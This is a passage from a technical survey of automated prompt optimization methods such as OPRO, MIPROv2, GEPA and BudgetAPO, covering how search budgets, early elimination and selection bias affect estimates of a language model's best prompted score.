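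The optimizer model can use the list to imitate whatever the better instructions have in common. The only feedback on each instruction is a single score, so the list does not show which questions the subject model got wrong or why. The search returns the instruction with the highest score.

Google's PaLM 2-L answered 34.0% of GSM8K problems correctly with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". The best OPRO instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", raised accuracy to 80.2%. Yang and colleagues list the instructions with the highest test accuracies, so these figures may include some selection bias. A longer step-by-step sentence that APE had found for InstructGPT scored higher than "Let's think step by step" on that model, but only 58.8% on PaLM 2-L.

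A more capable optimizer model did not always write better prompts. GPT-4's best instruction scored 74.5%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's best scored 78.5%. PaLM 2-L reached 79.9% with "Break this down", an instruction from its own search.

### Searching over combinations

A prompt with both an instruction and demonstrations is harder to tune, because the best instruction may depend on which demonstrations follow it. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, which searches over both at once. A later version, MIPROv2, is now widely used through DSPy.

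The method begins by bootstrapping several sets of demonstrations, as random search does. It then gives the optimizer model a summary of the dataset, a description of the program that will use the prompt, and some of the bootstrapped demonstrations, and asks it for a list of instructions. Both lists then stay fixed, and the method has to pick one entry from each. With 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations, there are 324 combinations for a single prompt.

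MIPROv2 chooses which combinations to try with a form of Bayesian optimization, which uses past results to predict where good ones are likely. The particular algorithm, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, divides past trials into a better group and a worse group. For a combination $c$, it estimates how common such choices are in each group and favours combinations with a high ratio:

$$\frac{P(c\mid\text{better group})}{P(c\mid\text{worse group})}$$

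If an instruction appears in many high-scoring trials and few low-scoring ones, later trials will use it more often. Each trial runs the subject model on a small random batch of examples, so its score is noisy. At intervals, the search takes the combination with the best average score so far and tests it on the full set of examples. When the search ends, it returns the combination with the best score on the full set.

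Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested several versions on seven tasks, with Llama-3-8B as the subject model and GPT-3.5 usually writing the instructions. The table gives average test scores over five runs on three of the tasks. HotPotQA questions require information from two Wikipedia articles. Its conditional version adds rules for how to format each type of answer, such as a person, date or place. The third task is to predict heart disease from 13 measurements.

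| What the search may change | HotPotQA | HotPotQA with rules | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (seed prompt) | 36.1 | 6.0 | 26.8 |
| Instructions | 36.8 | 14.6 | 25.8 |
| Demonstrations (random search) | 45.8 | 10.4 | 79.2 |
| Both (MIPRO) | 46.4 | 23.3 | 74.2 |

Demonstrations brought most of the improvement on HotPotQA and the heart disease task. Instructions mattered more when the task had rules that a few examples couldn't convey. Even then, the seed prompt had to state the rules, because the optimizers couldn't infer them all from the data.

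In the heart disease column, a search also fell short of the prompt ceiling. Letting instructions vary as well as demonstrations can't lower that ceiling, yet the wider search scored five points less than random search over demonstrations alone. It also scored lower on the training examples, 75.2 against 78.4, so overfitting was not the only cause. The wider search failed to find a combination as good as one the narrower search found.

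The demonstrations sometimes come from a stronger model than the one being tested. On two harder tasks, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had GPT-4o write them for Llama-3-8B. This may improve the prompt, but it also adds GPT-4o's reasoning to it. For a best-case estimate of what Llama-3-8B learned in training, it is safer to use the model's own correct answers as demonstrations.

### Revising prompts after reading the failures

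GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, gives the optimizer model much more information than a score (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It divides the search set into feedback examples, which the optimizer model may read in full, and selection examples, which it uses only for scoring. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts that at first contains only the seed. In each round, it picks one prompt and runs the subject model with it on three feedback examples. The optimizer model then reads the prompt, the subject model's outputs and reasoning, the scores, and any comments from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message. It writes a revised instruction, which GEPA tests on the same three examples.

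If the score has gone up, GEPA adds the revision to the pool and scores it on all the selection examples. Otherwise, GEPA discards the revision. When the budget runs out, the search returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection examples. GEPA does not tune a separate list of demonstrations, although the optimizer model may write examples into an instruction. For systems with several prompts, an optional step called Merge combines parts from two successful lines of revision.

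Under GEPA's standard settings, the optimizer model is told to include "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" in the instruction, because the subject model may not have this information later. This encourages prompts that supply knowledge, which affects what the final score measures.

In an experiment on programming AMD's neural processing chips, the scoring program returned relevant sections of technical manuals along with the error messages. GPT-4o's code had used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity, even after up to ten attempts per task. When GPT-4o was given a single prompt from GEPA, and no access to the manuals, its code used 26.85%. GEPA had searched for the prompt on the same tasks, so some of the gain may be specific to them. To keep facts like those in the manuals out of the prompt, an evaluator would have to rewrite the request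 and filter the feedback.

The 2026 version of the paper compares GEPA with MIPROv2 on six benchmarks at nearly equal budgets. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score was 53.0 with the seed prompts, 58.7 after MIPROv2 and 65.2 after GEPA. The open model Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2, 47.8 and 54.9. Four of the benchmarks use systems that call the model several times with different prompts, so their scores don't estimate the most the model can do with a single prompt. The other two, both mathematical, use one prompt. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 58.2 to 64.1 on LiveBench-Math and from 49.3 to 59.3 on AIME-2025, a school mathematics competition. The AIME result is less certain because it is based on only 30 problems, each attempted five times.

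Agrawal and colleagues also searched for an instruction that would lower the score without contradicting the task. The instruction they found contained trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and it cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model had copied the placeholder from the formatting rule where its answer should have been. Like Phi-4's unreadable outputs, the drop is therefore weak evidence about the model's mathematical ability.

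### Two rounds of a search, with Pareto selection

This example search is invented but follows GEPA's steps. The task is to read a medical note and give the patient's current weight in kilograms. There are four selection notes, and the seed prompt is "Give the patient's weight in kilograms." With this prompt, the subject model tends to copy the first weight it finds, and it gets two of the four selection notes right.

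In the first round, GEPA runs the seed prompt on three feedback notes. One gives a single weight in kilograms, one mentions last year's weight before today's, and one gives the weight in pounds. The subject model gets only the first right. After reading the two failures, the optimizer model writes revision A: "List every weight in the note with its date. Use the latest. If it is in pounds, divide by 2.205. Give only the number." With revision A, the subject model gets all three right, so GEPA adds the revision to the pool. The subject model then gets three of the four selection notes right with revision A. It fails on a note that records today's weight and then a target weight for August, because the target has the latest date.

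GEPA now uses Pareto selection to choose which prompt to revise next, whereas a greedy search would pick revision A because it has the higher average. For each selection note, GEPA finds the prompts with the best score on that note. From these, it removes any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every note and better on at least one. It then draws one of the remaining prompts at random, with a chance proportional to the number of notes on which that prompt is best or tied for best.

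Neither prompt dominates the other, since only the seed prompt gets the note with the target weight right. The seed is among the best on two notes and revision A on three, so the seed has a 40% chance of being drawn and revision A has a 60% chance. Suppose the draw picks the seed. GEPA runs it on three new feedback notes, and the seed fails on one that begins with an old weight and one that begins with a target weight. The optimizer model then writes revision B: "Give the weight measured at this visit, in kilograms. Ignore target weights and weights from earlier visits." Revision B gets all three notes right, up from one, so GEPA scores it on the selection notes. In the table, 1 marks a correct answer.

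| Prompt | Single weight in kg | Old weight first | Weight in pounds | Target dated August | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Revision A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Revision B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |

Revision B does at least as well as the seed on every note and better on one, so the seed can no longer be drawn for revision. Revisions A and B are each among the best on three notes and are equally likely to be drawn in the next round. Revising either could produce a prompt that both converts pounds and ignores targets. If the budget ended here, the search would have to break a tie between the two, although a single prompt with both rules might get all four notes right. The search has used 24 runs of the subject model so far, four to score the seed and ten in each of the two rounds.

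A greedy search, which always revises the best prompt so far, would have spent the second round on revision A and might never have returned to the seed. Agrawal and colleagues compared greedy search with Pareto selection on four benchmarks, using Qwen3 8B. The average score was 48.8 with the seed prompts, 54.9 with greedy search, and 61.3 with Pareto selection. Beam search, which keeps the few prompts with the highest average scores, reached 54.0.

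### What the methods miss

All four methods can test only prompts that the optimizer model writes or that the software assembles from bootstrapped answers, so they are unlikely to find the best prompt if the optimizer model would almost never produce it. Each method also holds some parts of the prompt fixed. APE and OPRO don't search over demonstrations. MIPROv2 can't improve its instructions after it has seen how they perform. DSPy arranges the fields of the prompt with a standard template that the optimizers normally don't change. A search over instructions and demonstrations may therefore miss a large gain if the model is as sensitive to layout as some that Sclar and colleagues tested.

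A search can also find a good prompt and discard it. GEPA first tests each revision on only three examples. Suppose a revision raises the true accuracy from 50% to 60%, and the results of the two prompts are independent. The revision will beat its parent only about 44% of the time. A revision that lowers accuracy to 40% would pass the same test about 25% of the time. Both prompts actually face the same questions, so ties are probably more common and good revisions fail even more often. Larger batches would reduce these errors but allow fewer rounds on the same budget. APE's early filtering and MIPROv2's small batches carry a similar risk.

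Searches can also get stuck at a prompt that no small revision improves, even though a very different prompt would do better. Yang and colleagues tested OPRO on a problem where the best answer is known, finding the shortest route through a set of points. All three optimizer models found the shortest route in every test with 10 points, but none found it with 50. On average, GPT-4's 50-point routes were 11% too long, GPT-3.5-turbo's were 133% too long, and those of text-bison, a Google model, were 220% too long. On a benchmark, the model's best possible score isn't known, so when scores stop rising, an evaluator can't tell whether the search has reached that score or stalled far below it.

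The GEPA experiments contain evidence that a search can miss better prompts within its own prompt space. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts averaged 62.0, compared with 58.7 for the prompts that MIPROv2 had found by searching on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. MIPROv2 can return any instruction its optimizer model writes, so it could have returned the better prompts but did not find them. Some searches also returned prompts that scored lower than the ones they started from. On AIME-2025, Qwen3 8B scored 27.3 with the seed prompt and 20.0 with MIPROv2's, though with 30 problems chance could explain much of that difference.

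None of these methods can guarantee finding the best prompt, because there are too many to test and the hardness result of Yu and colleagues makes a general shortcut unlikely. An evaluator can run several searches on the same prompt space, with different methods or different random draws. If one search reaches 70% on the held-out test set and another reaches 62%, the second fell at least about eight points below the ceiling, apart from sampling error. If the searches agree, they may still have missed the same better prompts, especially if they used the same optimizer model.

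## What a search budget buys

A longer search has more chances to find a better prompt, so a score from a prompt search means little unless the evaluator also states the search budget. Even with the same budget, one search might test many prompts quickly while another tests a few thoroughly.

### Ways to count the budget

A search budget can be measured in subject-model calls, where one call runs one prompt on one example. Scoring 20 candidate prompts on 50 examples each therefore takes 1,000 calls. Counting only the candidate prompts is simplest, but it leaves out how many examples the search uses to score each one.

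If a budget is measured in calls, a call with a one-line instruction counts the same as a call with five long demonstrations, although the second uses more tokens. *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) instead limited each search to 5 million input tokens. Its optimizer, also called CAPO, searches over both instructions and demonstrations, and demonstrations made up about two-thirds of the tokens in its prompts.

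A cap on input tokens can leave out most of the cost of a search, because providers charge more for each output token, especially when the subject model writes out long reasoning. Zehle and colleagues estimated that EvoPrompt, an earlier optimizer, needs 4 to 6 million input tokens and 2 to 3 million output tokens per task at its original settings. At the prices they used, one search would cost about $34 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with Claude Opus 4, with output tokens accounting for at least 70% of both totals.

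Many budgets also leave out the optimizer model. In CAPO's searches, the same model wrote and ran the candidate prompts, and running them took 97% of the input tokens while writing them took 3%. If the optimizer model cost about 30 times as much per token as the subject model, writing the prompts would cost about as much as running them. A budget in dollars would cover everything, but prices change, so another laboratory couldn't repeat the search under the same limit. A cap on subject-model calls is easier to reproduce if the evaluator also names the optimizer model and reports the tokens both models used.

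### More prompts or more examples

With a budget of $B$ calls, a search can score $n$ prompts on $m$ examples each as long as $nm\le B$. Increasing $n$ raises the chance that at least one of the prompts is very good, and increasing $m$ makes such a prompt easier to recognise, since the standard error of each score is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score on a single example.

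Suppose that the true accuracies of the candidate prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, that $\sigma$ is 50 points, and that each prompt gets its own examples. The prompt with the highest observed score is then better than the average prompt by an expected

$$e_n\,\frac{5^2}{\sqrt{5^2+50^2/m}}$$

points of true accuracy, where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table shows what 250 calls achieve.

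| Prompts | Examples per prompt | Standard error of each score | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 25 | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| 25 | 10 | 15.8 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 5 | 22.4 | 2.5 |

Testing 5 or 10 prompts works best here. With perfect scoring, the best of ten prompts would score 7.7 points above average, so noise removes more than half of the possible gain. If the prompts differed more from one another, testing more of them on fewer examples each would work better.

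### Searching with 250 calls

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, propose a method that sets the number of scoring examples separately for each task. Their optimizer, BudgetAPO, first runs the seed prompt on 16 examples and measures the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores, which lie between 0 and 1. The number of scoring examples is then

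$$s=\left(\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ is the standard error that the search will accept, by default 0.10, or ten points. BudgetAPO rounds $s$ to a whole number and keeps it between 10 and 30. If the seed prompt gets half the examples right, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 25. When nearly all the scores are alike, the formula gives a very small number, and BudgetAPO uses 10 examples.

In each round, the optimizer model sees the current prompt, its score and up to three of the examples it failed, and writes two new prompts. BudgetAPO scores both on the same $s$ examples and switches to a new prompt only if it beats the current one. The initial test takes 16 calls, scoring the seed prompt takes $s$ more, and each round takes $2s$. The number of complete rounds is therefore

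$$T(s)=\left\lfloor\frac{B-16-s}{2s}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 250 calls and 10 scoring examples, this is $224/20=11.2$, so the search completes 11 rounds and tries 22 new prompts. With 25 examples it is $209/50=4.18$, which allows four rounds and eight new prompts.

Using the same examples for every prompt makes comparisons more precise, because an easy or hard example affects both scores. Take two prompts that each get half of all questions right. If each is tested on 25 separate examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 14 points. If they share the examples and their results have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls to 9 points, which is still large when the improvements sought may be only a few points. Liu and colleagues also prove a conservative bound on the number of examples needed for a reliable comparison. For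 a true improvement of ten points at that correlation, the bound is 123 examples to keep the chance of rejecting the better prompt below 10%. One round of that size would not fit into 250 calls. The rule for $s$ is a practical compromise and doesn't guarantee correct decisions.

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues compared BudgetAPO with five other optimizers on five subject models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. The seven benchmarks covered questions that require combining several documents, instruction following, graduate-level knowledge and programming. Every search started from "You are a helpful assistant." and could call the subject model at most 250 times. Calls to the optimizer model, GLM-5, did not count toward this limit. They ran each combination of optimizer, subject model and benchmark with three random seeds, for 630 searches in total, and scored the returned prompts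 on held-out examples. In the table, GrIPS edits phrases in the prompt, and aPSF revises one component of the prompt at a time.

| Method | Average held-out score | Searches that returned the seed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 59.0 | n/a |
| GrIPS | 59.8 | 16% |
| GEPA | 59.9 | 86% |
| MIPROv2 | 61.0 | 0% |
| aPSF | 61.2 | 0% |
| OPRO | 61.5 | 24% |
| BudgetAPO | 63.5 | 13% |

BudgetAPO improved on the seed prompt by an average of 4.5 points, compared with 2.6 for OPRO, the next best. It had the highest average on all five subject models, by margins of 1.0 to 2.7 points, and its lead over each rival was statistically significant. However, Liu and colleagues were testing their own method, and no independent group took part in producing these results.

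More than a third of BudgetAPO's gain came from one benchmark, HotpotQA, where the average rose from 61.5 to 73.3. The HotpotQA scoring program takes the text after the last "Answer:" label, or the final line if there is no label, and measures how many words it shares with the expected answer. The seed prompt doesn't specify a format, so a prompt that asks for a short, labelled answer could score much higher without improving the model's reasoning. On the programming benchmark, MBPP+, the gain was only 0.8 points.

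GEPA often left the prompt unchanged, mostly because it starts by scoring the seed prompt on every selection example. On five of the seven benchmarks, Liu and colleagues gave it 300 of these examples, so this step alone needed more calls than the entire budget. On the other two they gave it 150, and fully scoring even one promising revision would have taken another 150 calls. The 86% rate of unchanged prompts therefore reflects these settings as much as the method, and a smaller selection set would probably have let GEPA search. On GPT-OSS-20B, GEPA's average rose from 60.0 with 300 calls to 64.3 with 350, once the first step fitted into the budget.

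When a search returns the seed prompt, the searched score is just another measurement of the seed prompt's score. The search may have tried many alternatives and found nothing better, or it may have run out of calls before it could accept any. An evaluator should report how often searches returned the seed prompt, because otherwise a model whose searches ran out of calls too early will look like one that prompting can't improve.

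BudgetAPO's advantage mostly disappeared with larger budgets. On Gemma-4-31B, its average stayed between 71.2 and 71.6 from 250 to 1,000 calls, while GEPA's rose from 67.1 to 71.9. On GPT-OSS-20B, BudgetAPO scored 67.0 with 150 calls and 65.2 with 500, so differences of a point or two between budgets may be due to chance.

The rule that sets $s$ has weaker support than the method as a whole. When Liu and colleagues replaced the rule with a fixed 20 examples, the average for Gemma-4-31B fell from 71.6 to 69.8. About two-thirds of that drop came from HotpotQA, where BudgetAPO's results had a standard deviation of six points across the three runs.

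Liu and colleagues also replaced GLM-5 with Qwen-3.5-27B as the optimizer model, using Gemma-4-31B as the subject. BudgetAPO's average changed from 71.2 to 70.6, GEPA's from 66.0 to 66.6 and OPRO's from 67.0 to 67.8, so the order stayed the same. Scores on individual benchmarks changed more. On CollIE, which tests whether a text meets a set of constraints, BudgetAPO fell from 76.5 to 70.5 and OPRO overtook it. With only one run per benchmark, it is hard to separate the effect of the optimizer model from chance.

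### Dropping weak prompts early

BudgetAPO tests every candidate prompt on the same number of examples. A search can also stop testing prompts that do badly and use the remaining calls on the rest. Statisticians study this problem as fixed-budget best-arm identification. In the standard example, a player has a fixed number of plays on a row of slot machines, or "arms", whose average payouts are unknown. The player wants to identify the best machine by the end, however much the plays themselves win.

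*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to prompts in a framework called TRIPLE. Each prompt is an arm, and each play runs the subject model once. One version uses sequential halving, which divides the budget into equal phases and drops the worse half of the remaining prompts after each phase. With 30 prompts and 150 calls, there are five phases of 30 calls. The first phase tests all 30 prompts once, the second tests 15 prompts twice, and the last tests two finalists 15 times each. The finalists get almost 30 tests each in total, compared with five if the search divided the calls equally. But each prompt gets only one test in the first phase, so a prompt with 60% accuracy has a 40% chance of failing it and may be dropped immediately.

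Another version, continuous rejection, can drop a prompt after any call. Shi and colleagues compared sequential halving and continuous rejection against testing every prompt equally, on 12 tasks with 30 prompts and 150 calls. For GPT-3.5, sequential halving chose prompts with an average test accuracy 15% higher, in relative terms, than equal testing did. For continuous rejection, the gain was 12%. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at 900 calls, or 30 per prompt, all the methods did about equally well.

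If the pool is larger than the budget, the search can't test every prompt. Shi and colleagues handled this case, with 150 prompts and 100 calls, by converting the text of each prompt into a vector. Prompts with similar vectors often have similar scores, so testing one also gives information about its neighbours. In *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) fit a statistical model to such vectors and use it to choose which prompt to test next. They prove that, under their assumptions, the choice converges on the best prompt in a fixed pool as the number of tests grows, but the proof doesn't cover prompts outside the pool.

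CAPO writes new prompts and eliminates weak ones during the same search, using a procedure called racing. It scores all the current prompts on a block of examples and compares them with a paired t-test, a statistical test for differences on the same examples. It drops any prompt that enough others significantly outperform, then scores the rest on the next block. The test uses a lenient 20% significance level so that weak prompts drop out quickly.

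Racing saved an average of 44% of the evaluations in tests with Llama-3.3-70B, but it didn't lead to better final prompts. After 5 million input tokens, CAPO scored 73.7% on GSM8K with racing and 75.0% without it. On AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, the scores were 88.8% and 89.2%. Both differences are within the variation between runs. But racing produced good prompts earlier in the search, which suggests, like the TRIPLE results, that early elimination helps most when the budget is small.

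### The expected best of k prompts

An evaluator who has already run a search may want to know how much a smaller budget would have achieved. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, developed a way to estimate this for hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training a model. It applies equally to prompts if the search draws them independently. Suppose the search has scored $N$ prompts and the scores, sorted from lowest to highest, are $v_1,\dots,v_N$. The estimated best score from only $k$ prompts is

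$$\hat E_k=\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_j\left[\left(\frac{j}{N}\right)^k-\left(\frac{j-1}{N}\right)^k\right]$$

The first term in brackets is the chance that $k$ random draws from the list all score $v_j$ or lower, and the second is the chance that they all score below $v_j$. The difference is the chance that $v_j$ is the best score among the $k$ draws. Plotting $\hat E_k$ against $k$ gives a curve of expected performance against budget.

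Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average whenever $k$ is more than 1 and the scores vary. The formula allows the same prompt to come up more than once among the $k$ draws, which wastes some of them. Their correction averages over all sets of $k$ different prompts:

$$\hat U_k=\sum_{j=k}^{N}v_j\,\frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

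Here $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ prompts from $N$, and $\binom{j-1}{k-1}$ counts the choices in which prompt $j$ is the best. Suppose five prompts score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. For $k=2$, there are ten pairs. The score of 70 is the best in four of them, 65 in three, 60 in two and 55 in one, so the corrected estimate is 65, compared with 64 from the original formula.

| Prompts tried ($k$) | Dodge and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
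|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 66.0 | 67.5 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 69.0 |
| 5 | 67.9 | 70.0 |

The error can reverse a comparison. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations, based on two neural networks for classifying documents, the original formula ranked the wrong network first for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. They also tested the usual error bars for the curve, which are computed by resampling the observed scores many times. With 50 trials, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by $k=20$. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) offers confidence bands that don't require any particular distribution of scores. These bands are exact for the median best score if scores can take any value in a range, but accuracy on a small search set doesn't meet that condition because it can take only a few values.

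Both formulas suit APE's single pool of instructions or a random search over demonstrations, but not OPRO, MIPROv2 or GEPA, which use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so the order of the trials matters. For those methods, the evaluator has to repeat the whole search at each budget. Liu and colleagues did this at seven budgets on GPT-OSS-20B, running 882 searches across the six methods. The evaluator also needs held-out scores to avoid selection bias.

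These curves usually flatten as the budget grows, but the level they approach is not necessarily the prompt ceiling. Part of the flattening comes from the calculation, because neither estimate can exceed the highest score in the list, so the curve has to level off as $k$ approaches $N$. Dodge and colleagues make no claim about what would happen beyond the budget used.

Even if one search has stopped improving, a different one may do much better. Zehle and colleagues chose their limit of 5 million tokens so that EvoPrompt would probably have stopped improving by then. With Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K, EvoPrompt reached 50.9%, while CAPO reached 73.7% under the same limit. CAPO can add demonstrations and EvoPrompt can't, but CAPO still scored 59.2% without them. When Zehle and colleagues started CAPO from generic instructions instead of task-specific ones, it reached 82.9%, nine points more. A flat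 curve therefore shows only that one search method, from one starting point, has stopped finding better prompts.

### Extrapolating beyond the budget

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, try to estimate the best possible score from a limited random search. They assume that, near the best hyperparameters, performance falls away smoothly in every direction, like the ground around the top of a hill. The chance that a random draw comes within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best score is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{\gamma/2}$, where $\gamma$ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. After $k$ draws, the typical gap between the best score so far and the best possible score shrinks in proportion to

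$$k^{-2/\gamma}$$

Halving the gap takes twice as many draws if $\gamma$ is 2, and eight times as many if it is 6. Random variation between training runs adds noise, which Lourie and colleagues assume is normally distributed with a constant spread. They fit the resulting formula to the best scores from the search to estimate the best possible score and predict how quickly further draws would approach it.

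In tests on three training problems, with 1,024 trained models for each, the formula closely matched the best 34% to 57% of the scores. When it was fitted to only 48 trials per problem, its confidence bands extended beyond all 48, whereas bands calculated without assumptions about the distribution became uninformative after 8. Users of the method must still judge by eye which scores are close enough to the best for the formula to apply.

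None of these tests involved prompts. An evaluator could meet some of the conditions by drawing prompts independently and scoring each on enough examples to make the noise roughly normal. The assumption that scores vary smoothly near the maximum is harder to justify. A small change in a numerical hyperparameter, such as the learning rate, usually has a small effect, but text has no such natural scale. Sclar and colleagues found that changes in spacing or punctuation could move a score by many points. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that the smoothness conditions behind some optimization methods may not hold for text prompts.

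Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, offers a more general approach. One of its main theorems shows that, under certain conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches a standard family of curves. An evaluator could fit one of these curves to the highest prompt scores without assuming that scores vary smoothly near the best prompt. But the draws would still have to be independent, and the tail would have to follow the same pattern beyond the scores already seen.

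That pattern would not hold if a few rare prompts contained something that all the others lacked. Suppose an optimizer model's ordinary prompts never score above 70%, but one in 100,000 of its proposals includes a procedure that raises the score to 90%. A search that draws 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of finding such a prompt. Without it, the fitted curve would probably put the limit near 70%. An evaluator can check an extrapolation by fitting the curve to the first 48 prompts and comparing its prediction with the next several hundred. An accurate prediction is some evidence of what more draws from the same optimizer model would find, but not of the prompt ceiling.

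## Overfitting to the search examples

The more prompts a search tries on the same examples, the more likely it is that the best prompt's score is partly due to chance or to quirks of those examples. Four problems can follow. First, the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which is called selection bias. Second, a prompt can contain rules or facts that fit only the examples the optimizer model has read. Third, a prompt that works on new questions of the same kind may still fail on a shifted task, such as a harder version of the original. Fourth, test questions can leak into the search.

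Selection bias and narrowly fitted rules inflate the score on the search set, but scoring the chosen prompt on a held-out test set removes that inflation. The held-out score is still a low estimate of the most the model can do, though it may be lower than necessary because the search picked a worse prompt. If the prompt fails on a shifted task, that doesn't make its score on the original task wrong. Leakage is the most serious problem because it makes the held-out score too high.

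### Selection bias

Suppose a search scores 20 prompts, each on its own sample of 50 examples, and every prompt has the same true accuracy of 60%. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{50}}\approx0.069$$

or about 7 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt should therefore score about 73%, which is 13 points too high. On new questions it would fall back to 60%. The table shows how the expected error depends on the number of prompts and examples when all the prompts are equally good.

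| Prompts | 50 examples each | 200 examples each | 500 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 12.9 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 8.7 | 5.5 |

Using four times as many examples halves the bias, whereas cutting the number of prompts from 100 to 20 removes only about a quarter of it. If the prompts differ in true accuracy, part of the top-scoring prompt's lead is real. For example, if 20 prompts have true accuracies averaging 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each is scored on 50 examples, the highest score would be about 16 points above the average true accuracy. About 5.5 of those points would be real and 10.5 would be bias.

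Most searches score all their prompts on the same examples. This makes comparisons more precise, as it did for BudgetAPO, and so reduces the selection bias. If the results of any two prompts on the same question have correlation $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. In the example with 20 equal prompts, it falls from 13 points to about 8 when $\rho$ is 0.6, and to about 4 when $\rho$ is 0.9. But the prompts still share some luck, and all 20 may score five points too high because the 50 questions happened to be easy. Comparing the winner with the seed prompt on the same questions cancels this shared luck but leaves the selection bias.

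A small selection set can also hide a large difference between prompts. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied a panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat agents that judge whether evidence supports a claim. Several searches rewrote the agents' prompts, and Ji compared the results on 24 development examples, where each answer is worth 4.2 percentage points. Two of the rewritten panels tied at 16 correct answers, one more than the original panel. On 120 held-out examples, the original scored 53.3%, while one rewritten panel scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, so one search had improved the panel and the other had probably made it slightly worse.

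The better panel was the best of seven alternatives on those 120 examples, so its 5.8-point lead over the original may include some selection bias. Ji's significance test gave a p-value of 0.016, which rose to about 0.11 after correction for the seven comparisons. Repeated runs of the original panel also varied by about 3.3 points. A second test on 120 examples gave a gain of 5.0 points, which is better evidence because the first test had already singled out that comparison.

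### How many examples rule out a lucky winner

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. To cover $K$ prompts, one adds up the chances that each of them strays too far, a step known as a union bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the observed accuracy $\hat V(p)$ of every prompt on $m$ examples then satisfies

$$|\hat V(p)-V(p)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2m}}$$

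For 20 prompts, 50 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 26 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 1,340 examples. The number of examples required grows slowly with the number of prompts, so 2,000 prompts require only about 2,260 examples for the same 5-point margin. The prompts may share examples, but the examples must be independent draws from the task, and the evaluator must have fixed all $K$ prompts before seeing any results on those examples.

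OPRO, GEPA and similar methods do not meet the last condition. If a prompt scores highest in the first round by luck, the optimizer model bases later prompts on it, so the quirks of the examples influence which prompts it writes. A different sample would have led to different prompts, so the bound must cover every prompt the search could have produced, not just those it did.

Suppose the optimizer model proposes one prompt per round and learns only whether the new prompt beat the current one on the selection examples. Each round has two possible results, and the next prompt can depend on which one occurs, so 20 rounds could lead to about a million different prompts. Estimating all their scores to within 5 points takes about 3,500 examples, compared with 1,340 for 20 fixed prompts. The number of possible prompts grows much faster when the optimizer model gets more information, such as a numerical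 score or, especially, the full text of a failed answer. In the limit, the bound has to cover the whole prompt space, which is why Yu and colleagues' formula required millions of examples.

A fresh test set avoids this problem. The evaluator measures only one prompt on it, so $K$ is 1 however adaptive the search was. A margin of 5 points then requires 738 questions under Hoeffding's inequality, or fewer than 400 under the usual normal approximation.

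PAC-Bayes bounds offer another way to cover an adaptive search. Before seeing the data, the evaluator chooses a prior, which assigns a probability $\pi(p)$ to every possible prompt. For a search that returns a single prompt, a standard form of the bound is

$$\text{true error}\le\text{observed error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(p))+\ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The margin depends on how improbable the returned prompt was under the prior, not on how many prompts the search tried. If the prior gives $K$ prompts equal probability, $\ln(1/\pi(p))$ is $\ln K$, much as in the union bound. A language model can supply a more useful prior, because it gives short, natural sentences a much higher probability than long or odd ones.

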